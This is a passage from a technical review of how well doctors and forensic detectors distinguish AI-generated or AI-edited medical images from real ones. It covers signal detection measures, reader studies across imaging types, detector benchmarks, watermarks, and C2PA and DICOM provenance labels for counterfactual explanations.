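The two basic results are sensitivity, the share of generated images that readers call generated, and specificity, the share of real images that they call real. Some authors swap the terms, so anyone comparing studies has to check how each one uses them. Park and colleagues use "specificity" for the detection of generated images, and Sodmann and colleagues use the terms one way in their abstract and the other way in their discussion.

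Wang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 45.0% and a specificity of 92.4% for chest X-rays, and Sodmann and colleagues report 66% and 80% for polyps. The higher sensitivity for polyps may not mean that those readers were better at spotting generated images, because a reader can raise sensitivity by answering "generated" more often, which also produces more false alarms. Raw accuracy can mislead too. The chest X-ray readers were right about 55% of all images, but answering "generated" every time would have scored 80%, because 80% of the images were generated. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for that imbalance and gives 68.7% for the X-rays and 73% for the polyps, but it still depends partly on how readily readers answer "generated".

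Signal detection theory separates them. It assumes that every image gives the reader some impression of artificiality, that generated images give a stronger impression on average, and that the reader answers "generated" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the sensitivity and F is the share of real images that readers call generated, which is 1 minus the specificity. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The result d′ is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of image give, and it is 0 for a reader who cannot tell them apart. The result c shows where the threshold lies. It is 0 for a reader who favours neither answer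 and positive for one who leans towards "real".

Neither study reports d′ or c, but both can be calculated from the pooled rates. For the chest X-rays, z(0.450) is −0.13 and z(0.076) is −1.43, so d′ is about 1.31 and c about 0.78. For the polyps, z(0.66) is 0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.25 and c about 0.21. The two groups told generated images from real ones about equally well, and sensitivity differed mostly because the radiologists were more reluctant to call an image generated. With the same d′ but the polyp readers' threshold, the radiologists would have caught about 67% of the generated X-rays and recognised about 81% of the real ones, almost exactly the polyp result.

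The table also includes Park and colleagues' CT slices and a small test from *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), in which two neuroradiologists judged MRI scans of pituitary tumours.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 45% | 92% | 69% | 1.31 | 0.78 |
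| Polyps | 66% | 80% | 73% | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| CT slices | 52% | 67% | 59% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Pituitary MRI | 19% | 82% | 50% | about 0 | 0.90 |

The neuroradiologists leaned towards "real" about as strongly as the chest radiologists did, but they could hardly tell real images from generated ones. Only d′ shows this difference clearly. It can also be converted into an expected score on a side-by-side test, which is 82% for the chest X-rays and 81% for the polyps. Wang and colleagues' actual pairs also gave 82%, but the match is a coincidence because the altered images in those pairs were all ones the reader had already missed.

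These figures are approximate. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling readers only if their ability and bias are similar, and Wang and colleagues' readers differed a great deal. Of the 320 X-rays that one of the image models had altered, one radiologist missed 174 and another 305. The formulas also assume that impressions of real and generated images follow normal curves with equal spread. Researchers can check this assumption if they collect confidence ratings, but not from yes-or-no answers alone. Even a choice between high and low confidence, which Sodmann and colleagues used, gives a four-step scale from surely real to surely generated. The radiologists' caution may also be partly due to the 80% share of generated images, given what Groh and colleagues found, although the shift in their experiment was much smaller than the 21-point gap here.

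### How much a verdict of "generated" is worth

When a radiologist calls an image generated, the chance that this is correct depends on how common generated images are. At the rates from the chest X-ray study, the call would be right about 86% of the time if half the images were generated. In the study itself, four in five were generated, and the call was right 96% of the time.

Suppose a hospital asks the same radiologists to look for generated X-rays that were accidentally mixed into its archive, and one image in a hundred is generated. Out of 10,000 images, they would catch 45 of the 100 generated ones and mislabel about 750 of the 9,900 real ones as generated. A "generated" verdict would be right about 6% of the time, or about 3% at the polyp readers' less cautious threshold. A "real" verdict would be right 99.4% of the time, which is only slightly above the 99% of the archive that is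 real.

This calculation keeps the readers' rates fixed while the share of generated images changes, but Groh and colleagues' results suggest that the rates would change too. People who saw fewer fakes made more false accusations, which would lower the 6% further. But radiologists who almost never see a generated image may stop suspecting any.

### Why "no better than chance" does not mean "indistinguishable"

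Readers in a study by Park and colleagues told generated CT slices from real ones with 59.4% accuracy, well above chance (P < 0.001), although the paper concluded that the generated slices were "indistinguishable from real images". The readers labelled 51.9% of the generated slices as generated, which did not differ significantly from 50% (P = 0.29). But they gave only 33% of the real slices that label, and people who could not tell the difference would have used it equally often for both. Park and colleagues attributed the overall accuracy mainly to the readers' familiarity with real scans, but recognising real scans is still a way of telling them from generated ones.

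Guessing gives a sensitivity of 50% only if the expert answers "generated" half the time. Testing for chance performance therefore means comparing sensitivity with the rate at which the expert labels real cases as generated, or comparing d′ with 0. The neuroradiologists in the pituitary test caught fewer than one in five generated scans, far below 50%, but they were close to guessing because they labeled real scans as generated just as rarely.

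Even with the right comparison, a non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. If a reader whose true accuracy is 60% judges 50 images, half of them real, a standard significance test would miss this ability about three times in four. Myong and colleagues tested five radiologists, whose sensitivity ranged from 38% to 76%, and found no significant difference from guessing (P = 0.284). Their abstract gives the average sensitivity as 53.5% and their results section as 57.8%, and the individual scores support the higher figure. With so few readers and such varied scores, the test could easily have missed a real ability. The radiologists' overall accuracy, 66.2%, was significantly above chance.

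To support a claim of "indistinguishable", researchers need to decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore and then show that the whole range of plausible values is smaller. Suppose they want to pin down a rate near 50% to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. The number of judgements they need is

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

and they need that many for the generated images and again for the real ones. The formula assumes independent judgements, which visual Turing tests do not provide. One reader's answers share that reader's eyesight and caution, and all answers about one image share its flaws. If each reader judges 20 generated images and the answers of a single reader have a correlation of just 0.05, the usual correction nearly doubles the requirement, to about 750 judgements from 38 readers. It rises again once the correction allows for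 shared images. Extra readers also can't make up for a small set of images, because 50 specialists who judge the same 20 pictures still reveal little about the generator's other output.

Published margins of error often don't account for judgements that are not independent. Sodmann and colleagues report a sensitivity of 66% with a 95% interval of 65% to 67%. Their 53 readers made 1,060 judgements of generated polyps, and even if all of these had been independent, the margin would have been about three points either way instead of one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled answers are not independent and serve only as a description. They say a proper analysis would have to model readers and images together.

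### How often researchers run the test, and what it leaves out

Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies from 2020 to 2025 that used generated medical images to train diagnostic software. Only 50 had human readers assess the images. Another 63 used only automated measures, and the remaining 47 reported no assessment of image quality. Readers were most often asked to tell real images from generated ones, but most of the reader studies left out essential details of their methods. The reviewers want future studies to report the readers' expertise, whether they knew the images' origin, whether the images appeared in random order, how any rating scale was defined, and how much the readers agreed.

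The review covers a related use of generated images, not explanations. It also excludes tissue slides and any method that alters an existing image, which is how most counterfactuals are made. Its count therefore can't show how often people who build explainers run such tests, but it gives little reason to assume that a medical image generator has been tested this way.

A generator whose images pass as real may still show the disease incorrectly. Wang and colleagues told participants which disease each X-ray was supposed to show but did not check whether the image showed it correctly. Myong and colleagues asked radiologists for diagnoses in a separate task, and their answers matched the intended label on 73.7% of generated X-rays and 58.6% of real ones. The higher score on generated images came from enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. For lung masses, which are smaller, the score was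 lower on generated images (25% against 39%), though that difference was not significant. Myong and colleagues suspect that the generator exaggerates large, distinctive signs. A doctor who learned from such images might expect real disease to look more obvious than it does.

The test also has no bearing on faithfulness, because the classifier takes no part in it.

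## How well experts have done in such tests

When experts know that some images are generated, they usually do better than chance but are not reliable. In three studies from 2026 that report both rates, they caught on average 45% to 75% of generated images and mistook 8% to 20% of real ones for generated. It matters for explanations that experts miss edited copies of real images more often than images generated from scratch, and that a few images fool almost everyone.

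### Images generated from scratch

Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published a test in *Radiology* in March 2026 (abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*). Seventeen radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave diagnoses, without knowing that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made half of them. Only seven noticed, as the previous section mentioned. Once the radiologists knew, they correctly classified 75% of the images as real or generated (95% interval 68% to 81%). On 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a diffusion model built to generate such images, they scored 70% (62% to 78%). Guessing would have given 50% on both sets.

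Individual radiologists' scores on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58% to 92%, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the society that publishes *Radiology*. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both generated and real X-rays. The generated images evidently showed their intended findings clearly enough to read, which may be why ten of the radiologists noticed nothing odd while diagnosing.

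Tordjman and colleagues gave the same task to four multimodal models, which are chatbots that accept images. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o itself judged 85% of the images correctly, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the RoentGen images, the scores ranged from 52% to 89%. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores have little lasting value, but the spread is a reason not to ask just any chatbot whether an image is real.

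Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams ran a much larger test, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie describes in *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. They showed 20 generated and 10 real images to 182 radiologists, who recognised 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the real ones. Scores were higher for X-rays (91%) and ultrasound (88%) than for MRI (77%) and CT (70%), but each of these figures is based on only a few images. Only 24% of the radiologists recognised one generated CT scan of a head, and 43% recognised another.

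Radiologists did better in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), correctly identifying 86% of real X-rays and 74% of generated ones. Combining their votes raised accuracy to 96.7%. The researchers concluded that generators could not yet produce highly realistic radiological images. Voting works when readers make different mistakes, because the majority then outvotes whoever is wrong. It would not have helped with the head CT that three-quarters of radiologists mistook for real, and it does not help a doctor who looks at an explanation without colleagues.

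Readers mostly report flaws in image quality. Several endoscopists in Sodmann and colleagues' study commented that they were mostly guessing and went by blurriness and reflections. Tordjman describes generated X-rays as too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, very symmetrical lungs, and clean fractures that often cross only one side of the bone. Visual clues also misled radiologists in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), who took real X-rays for generated ones because the images showed a pacemaker, catheter or surgical clip, or because the technique was poor.

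### Edited copies of real images

Wang and colleagues directly compared the two ways of making an image. For each of 320 patients with a chest disease, they gave the findings from the patient's report to two general-purpose image models. Each model made one X-ray from the text alone and another by altering a normal X-ray from a different person of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists identified 56.1% of the text-only images as generated, but only 34.0% of the edited ones. The gap appeared with both models and for all four diseases. With the stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-image-2, they identified 48.7% of the text-only images and 30.2% of the edited ones.

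This is probably because an edited image keeps the ribs, exposure and grain of a real one, so the model has to generate only the disease. Even so, the radiologists weren't guessing, since they labelled only 7.6% of the real X-rays as generated, far below 34.0%. They also agreed less about the edited images than about the text-only ones, so a second opinion would probably help less with edited images.

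In the side-by-side test described earlier, the radiologists identified 79.1% of the OpenAI model's edited X-rays that they had missed, and 84.4% of Google's. Each edited X-ray was paired with a real one other than the normal X-ray that the model had altered. The radiologists could therefore compare texture and sharpness but could not look for what the model had changed, which is the comparison a counterfactual is meant for.

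It may be even harder to notice that a lesion has been removed. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) erased lesions from real scans to test whether AI models would still report them. They used inpainting, in which software fills a marked area to match its surroundings. As a control, they also filled a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Doctors who did not know which images were edited then said whether each one looked edited.

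At telling real examples from generated ones, a radiologist scored 0.64 and a gastroenterologist 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two trainee doctors scored 0.54 and 0.55. The radiologist scored 0.53 when comparing erased lesions with control patches, so the missing lesion itself raised almost no suspicion. These are interim results from one specialist in each field, and two of the four readers are co-authors of the study.

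The same specialists still reported the finding on 16 of 36 images from which the main inpainting tool had erased it, compared with 5 of 36 images that had never shown a lesion. An erasure can leave behind part of the lesion or secondary signs of it in the surrounding tissue. An image can therefore look unedited and still not show the healthy organ described in its caption.

In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) erased lesions from mammograms to make extra training data. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which, and scored the edited ones slightly lower. The test could hardly have shown a large difference, because many of the real mammograms also scored only 2 or 3 out of 5. The radiologist complained of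 low contrast and cropped tissue in the original collection.

Six other radiologists rated a further selection of the edited mammograms and found them more convincing when the erased area was small. If this holds for other images, counterfactuals that stay closer to the original are harder to recognise as generated, because smaller changes leave fewer traces.

### Counterfactuals of the retina

Most of the images described so far were unrelated to explaining a classifier. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested actual counterfactuals, so their results deserve more weight here than those of larger studies. They used guided diffusion to add signs of diabetic eye disease to healthy fundus photographs (images of the back of the eye) or remove such signs from diseased ones.

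Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time for up to 20 seconds. Two were real, one was a counterfactual, and all three had the same diagnosis. Participants found the counterfactual in 36.3% of trials, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. An older method that doesn't use a generator tends to cover lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels, and the ophthalmologists picked out 90.4% of its images.

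Ilanchezian and colleagues call the diffusion images "indistinguishable" from real ones, which is slightly too strong. The 95% interval runs from 31.7% to 41.1%, and it treats 400 answers from ten people as independent. The average also combines healthy counterfactuals, made by removing disease, with diseased ones. Participants recognised the healthy ones more easily, with an odds ratio of 1.82 across both methods. If the same ratio applied to the diffusion images alone, participants would have recognised about 43% of the healthy counterfactuals and 29% of the diseased ones. The researchers suspect that the diffusion model smooths the image where it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces. Turning a melanoma into a mole also involves removing disease, so a dermatologist might notice similar smoothing.

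The same ophthalmologists did much better on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They beat chance for all four diagnoses and found 66.7% of the scans that the generator had altered to look normal. That is a d′ of about 1.1, not far below the figures for the polyps and chest X-rays in the previous section. The generator had filled in cavities left by disease without restoring the thickness of the layers around them. The drusen it added, which are deposits beneath the retina, sometimes formed suspiciously perfect waves.

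The difference between fundus and OCT images may be partly due to the test's design. Half of the fundus trials used the older method's crude images, which could have taught participants to look for the wrong flaws, whereas every OCT trial used images made by diffusion. But the anatomical errors alone are enough to explain the difference.

The table lists these results with the others. Scores from different tasks can be compared only relative to guessing, so the last column gives the score a reader would get with no ability to tell the images apart. For the chest X-rays in Wang and colleagues' test, this is the rate at which the radiologists labeled real images as generated.

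| Readers | Images | Score | Without any ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 radiologists | X-rays generated by GPT-4o | 75% right | 50% |
| 17 radiologists | Chest X-rays generated by RoentGen | 70% right | 50% |
| 182 radiologists | Generated scans of several kinds | 79% balanced accuracy | 50% |
| 53 endoscopists | Generated polyps | 73% right | 50% |
| 4 radiologists | Chest X-rays generated from text | 56% caught | 8% |
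| 4 radiologists | Chest X-rays edited from real ones | 34% caught | 8% |
| 6 ophthalmologists, 4 AI researchers | Edited fundus photographs | 36% found | 33% |
| 6 ophthalmologists | OCT scans edited to look normal | 67% found | 33% |

Experts can sometimes tell that a real image has been edited, as the last row shows. Editing a real image helps only to the extent that the generator can realistically render the anatomy it has to change.

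The fundus result has two further limitations. The researchers steered the diffusion model partly with a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, because using the more accurate classifier alone often produced barely visible changes. As with the similar method discussed earlier, the second classifier also influences what changes, so the explanations may have gained some realism by being less faithful. The method also depicted advanced disease poorly, mostly adding a few scattered bleeds when the researchers asked for severe cases.

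In a second test, five ophthalmologists decided whether each of 40 photographs showed disease serious enough to refer. They judged 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly. The researchers take this as evidence that the edits are clinically meaningful, but they used only counterfactuals that more than five participants had already mistaken for real. The test was also small, so true accuracy on the counterfactuals could be anywhere from about 64% to 88%, given the margin of error.

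### Whether expertise helps

The findings on expertise seem to conflict. Tordjman and colleagues found no link between years of practice and accuracy among radiologists with up to 40 years of experience. Cronshaw and Williams found no such link either, and experience made little difference to how well doctors did in *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*. Sodmann and colleagues found that less experienced endoscopists did significantly better than more experienced ones. In the largest study, however, people with relevant training did better than people without it.

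*Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (Hartung, Reuter and colleagues, 2024) tested 816 students at German universities on 16 microscope images of mouse kidney tissue, half of them generated. Students who had studied such images classified 69.3% correctly, and students who had never seen one classified 54.5% correctly. The "experts" were mostly undergraduates, so the study compares some training with none and does not show how well a pathologist could do. Both groups found the generated images harder to spot when the researchers had trained the generator on 15 real images instead of 3, a result that should hold even though the generator is now old.

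Most of the conflict disappears when familiarity with one kind of image is separated from length of career. Cronshaw and Williams' radiologists did slightly better on images from their own specialty (80.7% against 76.9%), and musculoskeletal radiologists did best in Tordjman and colleagues' test, which included many images of bones. Ilanchezian and colleagues' ophthalmologists clearly beat the AI researchers on OCT scans, where the generator made anatomical mistakes. Both groups scored close to chance on fundus photographs, where it made few. Medical knowledge seems to help when an image contains an error it can expose. Further years of practice add little, perhaps because diagnosis never requires doctors to judge whether a patient's scan is real.

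In one possible exception, Wang and colleagues' study, experience may help more when there is a real image to compare. On single edited X-rays, their radiologists with 20, 16, 13 and 4 years of experience caught 43%, 30%, 51% and 12%, with no steady trend. In the side-by-side test, the two most experienced picked out 98% and 92% of the images they had missed, compared with 71% and 69% for the other two. A sample of four radiologists is too small to settle whether experience made the difference.

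The two studies in which beginners did better are weak. Sodmann and colleagues' less experienced group had only seven people, all of whom had performed at least 400 colonoscopies. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four photographs of vitiligo, a disease in which patches of skin lose their colour. ChatGPT had generated one of the four. Eight of nine residents recognised it, but only 8 of 22 experienced dermatologists did, and all three leading specialists in the disease took it for real.

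The test included only one generated image, so this result may reflect a quirk of that picture. Based on the readers' overall scores, the experienced dermatologists mistook about 61% of the real photographs for generated ones, a higher share than the 36% of them who recognized the generated image. The residents mistook 44% of the real photographs for generated ones. The residents were younger, and the researchers could not separate the effect of experience from that of age or familiarity with digital pictures.

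After Shapiro and colleagues revealed which image was generated, they asked how one could tell. The residents mentioned texture or a general sense that something was off. All three leading specialists pointed out that the eyebrows and beard had kept their colour inside patches of white skin, where the hair usually turns white too. The specialists knew enough to identify the image as generated but had not applied that knowledge. Asking a specialist what is biologically wrong with a picture might therefore work better than asking whether it is real, though no one in this study tried that question first.

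For someone approving an explainer, seniority is a poor basis for choosing who checks its images. Measured performance on images from the same generator is a better guide, provided the test is large enough. In *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment*, two clinical experts each judged 20 pictures of the inner eyelid and scored 50% and 60%. The researchers concluded that neither could reliably tell real from generated images, but a test this small establishes little. The 60% score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

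### Counterfactuals and exemplars on the screen

None of these studies tested a complete explanation screen, so applying their results to one takes some inference. Counterfactuals are edited copies of real images, the kind of fake that Wang and colleagues' radiologists most often failed to spot. Exemplars such as ABELE's artificial melanomas are wholly generated, and experts would probably recognise more of them as fake. But the X-rays generated from text alone are an imperfect comparison for these exemplars, because ABELE builds them from variations on the patient's own photograph.

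If the screen labels the generated images, the doctor doesn't have to detect them but still has to decide which details to believe. Anyone who sees the patient's own image beside a counterfactual can tell that something has changed, and often where. But they can't tell from the comparison which changes altered the classifier's decision and which the generator made incidentally.

When Ilanchezian and colleagues let the diffusion model move further from a diseased photograph, the lesions disappeared completely, but the blood vessels also changed, and some became straighter. They suggest that the classifier may have learned to associate irregular vessels with the disease. The diffusion model may equally have redrawn the vessels for some other reason, and it is impossible to tell from the two images which explanation is right. An ophthalmologist who sees the pair could take the shape of the vessels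 as part of the reason for the diagnosis.

Reader studies usually test whether doctors can tell generated images from real ones, not whether they can tell which differences belong to the disease. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, medical students and doctors saw 18 pairs of X-rays, each with a real image and an altered version of the same patient showing a different condition, and tried to identify the generated one. This is much closer to how people view counterfactuals than Wang and colleagues' pairs, but captions on an explanation screen would normally identify the generated image. In a more useful test, doctors would mark every difference they notice and say which ones belong to the disease. If the test included some copies that the generator had reproduced without any intended edit, it would also show how often doctors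 find medical meaning in unintended changes.

With exemplars, the doctor has no original to compare with an artificial melanoma, and each detail could be a real feature of the disease, something the classifier responds to, or an invention of the generator. The vitiligo study suggests that knowing a picture is generated may prompt a specialist to look for biological errors, but also that a junior doctor may not find them. An explainer's developers could ask specialists to look for these errors before anyone else sees the images, but specialists can't check in advance images that the software generates during an appointment.

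Some screens may show retrieved examples next to generated ones. Doctors who know that some pictures are artificial will probably doubt real ones too. The endoscopists mistook 20% of real polyps for generated ones, and Cronshaw and Williams' radiologists did the same with about 17% of real scans. A doctor could dismiss a real patient's case, perhaps one with a biopsy result, because a pacemaker or a blurred edge made the picture look generated. The screen needs to label real pictures as clearly as generated ones.

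## Establishing an image's origin with detectors, watermarks and records

A label on the explanation screen protects only the people who see that screen. If someone copies a generated image of a melanoma into another document, its readers may see the image without the label. They can run forensic software, which looks for traces of generation in the pixels, or check for a mark that the maker attached to the image.

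### Traces in the pixels

Most generators build an image by enlarging small grids of numbers in stages. This leaves faint regularities between neighbouring pixels that a scanner or camera would not produce. Detectors bring them out by suppressing the visible content. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, do this for CT scans by replacing each pixel with

y(p₀) = Σ wᵢ [x(pᵢ) − x(p₀)]

where x(p₀) is the brightness of the pixel, x(pᵢ) is the brightness of a neighbour, and wᵢ is a weight that the detector learns. Where brightness is uniform, every difference is 0, so much of the anatomy drops out and small irregularities remain. The researchers also describe each slice as a sum of coarse and fine waves. In real CT slices, the strength of the waves falls off smoothly from coarse to fine. Generated slices show streaks and uneven patches among the fine waves, in a pattern that differs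 from one generator to the next.

Other detectors pass the image through a diffusion model, or through the encoder and decoder that many diffusion models use to compress images, and measure how much the result differs from the input (the reconstruction error). An image from a similar model tends to return almost unchanged, whereas a real photograph contains detail that the model can't reproduce. A recent detector for general images, *RED* (2026), compares reconstructions at several levels of detail and had the highest average accuracy of the detectors tested on six benchmarks.

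A third approach uses an existing image model to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers summarising its content. A small classifier then learns to separate the embeddings of real and generated images. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) built a detector this way in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* and tested it on images from 14 generators not used in training. Its average AUC was 97.4%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50%.

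None of these methods assesses the disease. *ForensicConcept* (2026) maps the areas that influence a detector and finds them scattered across backgrounds, textures and smooth regions. A doctor therefore can't tell from a verdict of "generated" whether the lesion itself is false.

### Results on medical images

In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) compared the three approaches on images from twelve medical generators, all of which had also supplied training images. AEROBLADE, a reconstruction detector, classified 62.7% of the images correctly, and a detector based on general embeddings classified 71.8% correctly. The researchers' own detector, which combines embeddings with noise traces, reached 91.6%. It scored 86.6% on retinal images from a generator it had not been trained on, and adding a few labelled examples raised that to 88.7%. Three medical specialists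 scored between 68.5% and 74.1% on samples from the same collection.

The CTForensics test was harder because each detector was trained on a single generator and then tested on nine others. The table gives the percentage of slices that each detector classified correctly. The averages for the nine unseen generators are calculated from the published results for each.

| Detector | Seen generator | Nine unseen | All ten | With blur | With JPG compression | With cropping and enlarging |
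|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard image classifier | 100 | 58 | 62 | 60 | 61 | 61 |
| UFD, based on embeddings | 100 | 67 | 70 | 69 | 70 | 70 |
| FerretNet, based on neighbouring pixels | 100 | 77 | 79 | 65 | 72 | 73 |
| FreqNet, based on frequencies | 100 | 85 | 87 | 76 | 86 | 84 |
| The researchers' detector | 100 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

A perfect score on the familiar generator barely predicts scores on the others. The last three columns also understate how much the alterations reduce accuracy, because the researchers altered only about half of the images. If accuracy on the unaltered half stayed the same, FerretNet scored about 50% on the blurred slices, which is no better than guessing. The researchers trained their own detector on blurred and compressed images, which probably helped it stay accurate.

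Even the 96% may partly reflect where the scans came from. All the real slices, in both training and testing, came from one public collection, while the generators had learned from various collections. A detector could therefore do well by recognising that collection.

A detector's cut-off between "real" and "generated" can also be wrong for a new generator. On slices from a generator called MedSyn, the researchers' detector was right only 81% of the time, although it scored nearly all the generated slices higher than the real ones. A hospital would need to set the cut-off using images of known origin from its own scanners.

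Detectors that anyone can use online do much worse. In the October 2026 study of scientific fraud discussed earlier, Luo and colleagues took 52 authentic laboratory figures and used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make a forged version of each that changed the apparent result. The figures were western blots, which show proteins as dark bands, and pictures of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. Three commercial detectors, designed mainly for general images, had AUCs of 79%, 73% and 49%. Twenty-four researchers who regularly review papers were right 50.5% of the time, and they called 38.5% of the forgeries and the same share of the authentic figures forged.

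Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, had already found large differences between such tools. One, Is It AI?, detected 96% of generated blots but also labelled 46% of authentic ones as generated. Another, Hive Moderation, detected only 19% of generated blots.

People who build explainers often train their own generators, which creates a further problem for detection. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) warns that a forensic detector may recognise a generator's images but miss those the same generator produces after being retrained on other data. A detector's published accuracy may therefore not apply to a particular explainer.

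### Edits inside a real scan

After a local edit, most of an image's pixels may still come from a real scanner. An altered 32-by-32-pixel patch covers only 0.4% of a 512-by-512 image, so a detector that averages its evidence over the whole image may miss it. Older forensic methods look for the boundary around pasted material. But Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that AI editors that follow written instructions re-synthesise the image even for a local change, leaving no such boundary. Traces may then cover the whole image, which could make it easier to tell that someone used an editor but harder to find what changed.

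Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, used ten AI editors to add lesions to 30,000 healthy scans and remove them from 30,000 diseased ones. Their detector classified 99.2% of test images correctly. When they left four of the editors out of its training, accuracy fell to 93.9%, and the detector misclassified about 7% of real scans as forged. That test still included forgeries from the six editors used in training. If the detector did as well on those as before, it caught only about 87% of forgeries from the other four.

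The detector was also poor at locating the edit. On average, the overlap between its predicted box and the true one was only 31% of their combined area. The dataset contains no scans that an editor reprocessed without adding or removing a lesion, so the detector may have learned to recognise the editors' processing and might also flag a harmless improvement in contrast.

CTForensics includes two sets of scans with added or removed tumours, and its best detector was about 90% accurate on both. But the researchers compared these scans with real slices from a different collection, so the detector may have told the two apart by their unedited parts.

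The builder of an explainer doesn't need to solve this problem, because they have both the original and the counterfactual. Subtracting one from the other shows every changed pixel. Chen and colleagues located the edits this way when they prepared their data.

### Marks added when the image is made

An invisible watermark is a pattern that software adds to the pixels. In its simplest form, the marked image is

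y = x + αw

where x is the original image, w is a pattern of +1s and −1s that the software generates from a secret key, and α is the strength of the mark. To read it, someone with the key multiplies each pixel of y by the matching value of w and averages the results. In an unmarked image the positive and negative products nearly cancel out. In a marked one the average is close to α.

The mark can be very weak because so many pixels contribute to the average. Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels, and their brightness varies independently by about 10 levels out of 256. The average for an unmarked image then typically differs from zero by 10/224, or about 0.045. A mark that changes each pixel by one level is practically invisible, but it shifts the average by 1, about 22 times that amount. If compression destroyed four-fifths of the pattern, the shift would fall to 0.2, which is still more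 than four times the typical variation in an unmarked image.

Moving the image by a single pixel would weaken the mark more than compression does, because the pattern would no longer line up and the average would fall to about zero. Cropping and resizing have the same effect. Practical systems therefore search for the right alignment, or use neural networks trained to write and read marks that survive such changes. Heavy blurring or shrinking can still destroy these marks, and a forger may be able to remove a mark by passing the image through another generator.

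A watermark could also spoil the explanation. Adversarial examples show that invisible changes can reverse a classifier's decision, so a watermark could change the classification of a counterfactual that only just reaches the intended class. Builders should therefore run the classifier on the image after adding the watermark.

Signed provenance records store an image's history outside its pixels. The best-known standard is C2PA, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record can name the software that made the image, identify it as generative, and list later edits. It also contains a hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters the content. The maker signs the record cryptographically, so a reader can check who signed it and whether the image has changed since. A signed record can still be false, and an image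 without a record isn't necessarily generated.

DICOM, the standard format in which hospitals store and exchange scans, has a way to label synthetic images. *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) defines an attribute called Synthetic Data (0008,001C), with the values YES and NO, that records whether "some or all of the content" was made artificially instead of faithfully representing acquired data. This includes a counterfactual, even if most of its pixels come from the patient. Anything derived from a file marked YES should also be marked YES.

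The attribute is optional, so a file without it could be either real or generated. Other fields may be misleading, because the standard allows a synthetic file to name the scanner it imitates and to give an X-ray tube voltage even though no X-rays were used. A separate entry can identify the equipment that synthesised the data.

These marks survive copying to different degrees. The table assumes ordinary software that makes no special effort to preserve them.

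| Mark | Exported as JPG or PNG | Screenshot | Pasted into a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICOM attribute | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| C2PA record | Usually lost | Lost | Usually lost |
| Invisible watermark | Usually survives | Often survives | Often survives, unless the picture is very small |
| Caption beside the image | Lost | Survives if it is in the frame | Lost unless someone copies it too |
| Words written into the image | Survive | Survive unless someone crops them out | Survive unless someone crops them out |

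Each mark fails in a different way, so a builder can combine them. If a file has lost its signed record, some systems use a watermark to look up the record in a database. Words inside the image are crude and may cover part of it, but they are the only mark in the table that is part of the pixels and readable without software.

### From the explainer's screen to a training set

Marking works only if the maker cooperates. AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI tricking even academic journals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* had to withdraw a published paper containing a clinical image that someone had altered with AI. A forger will not set a DICOM attribute to YES, and according to the DICOM standard, the attribute isn't meant to stop forgers. A forger can also keep trying until an image passes a detector, so even a good detector offers limited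 protection.

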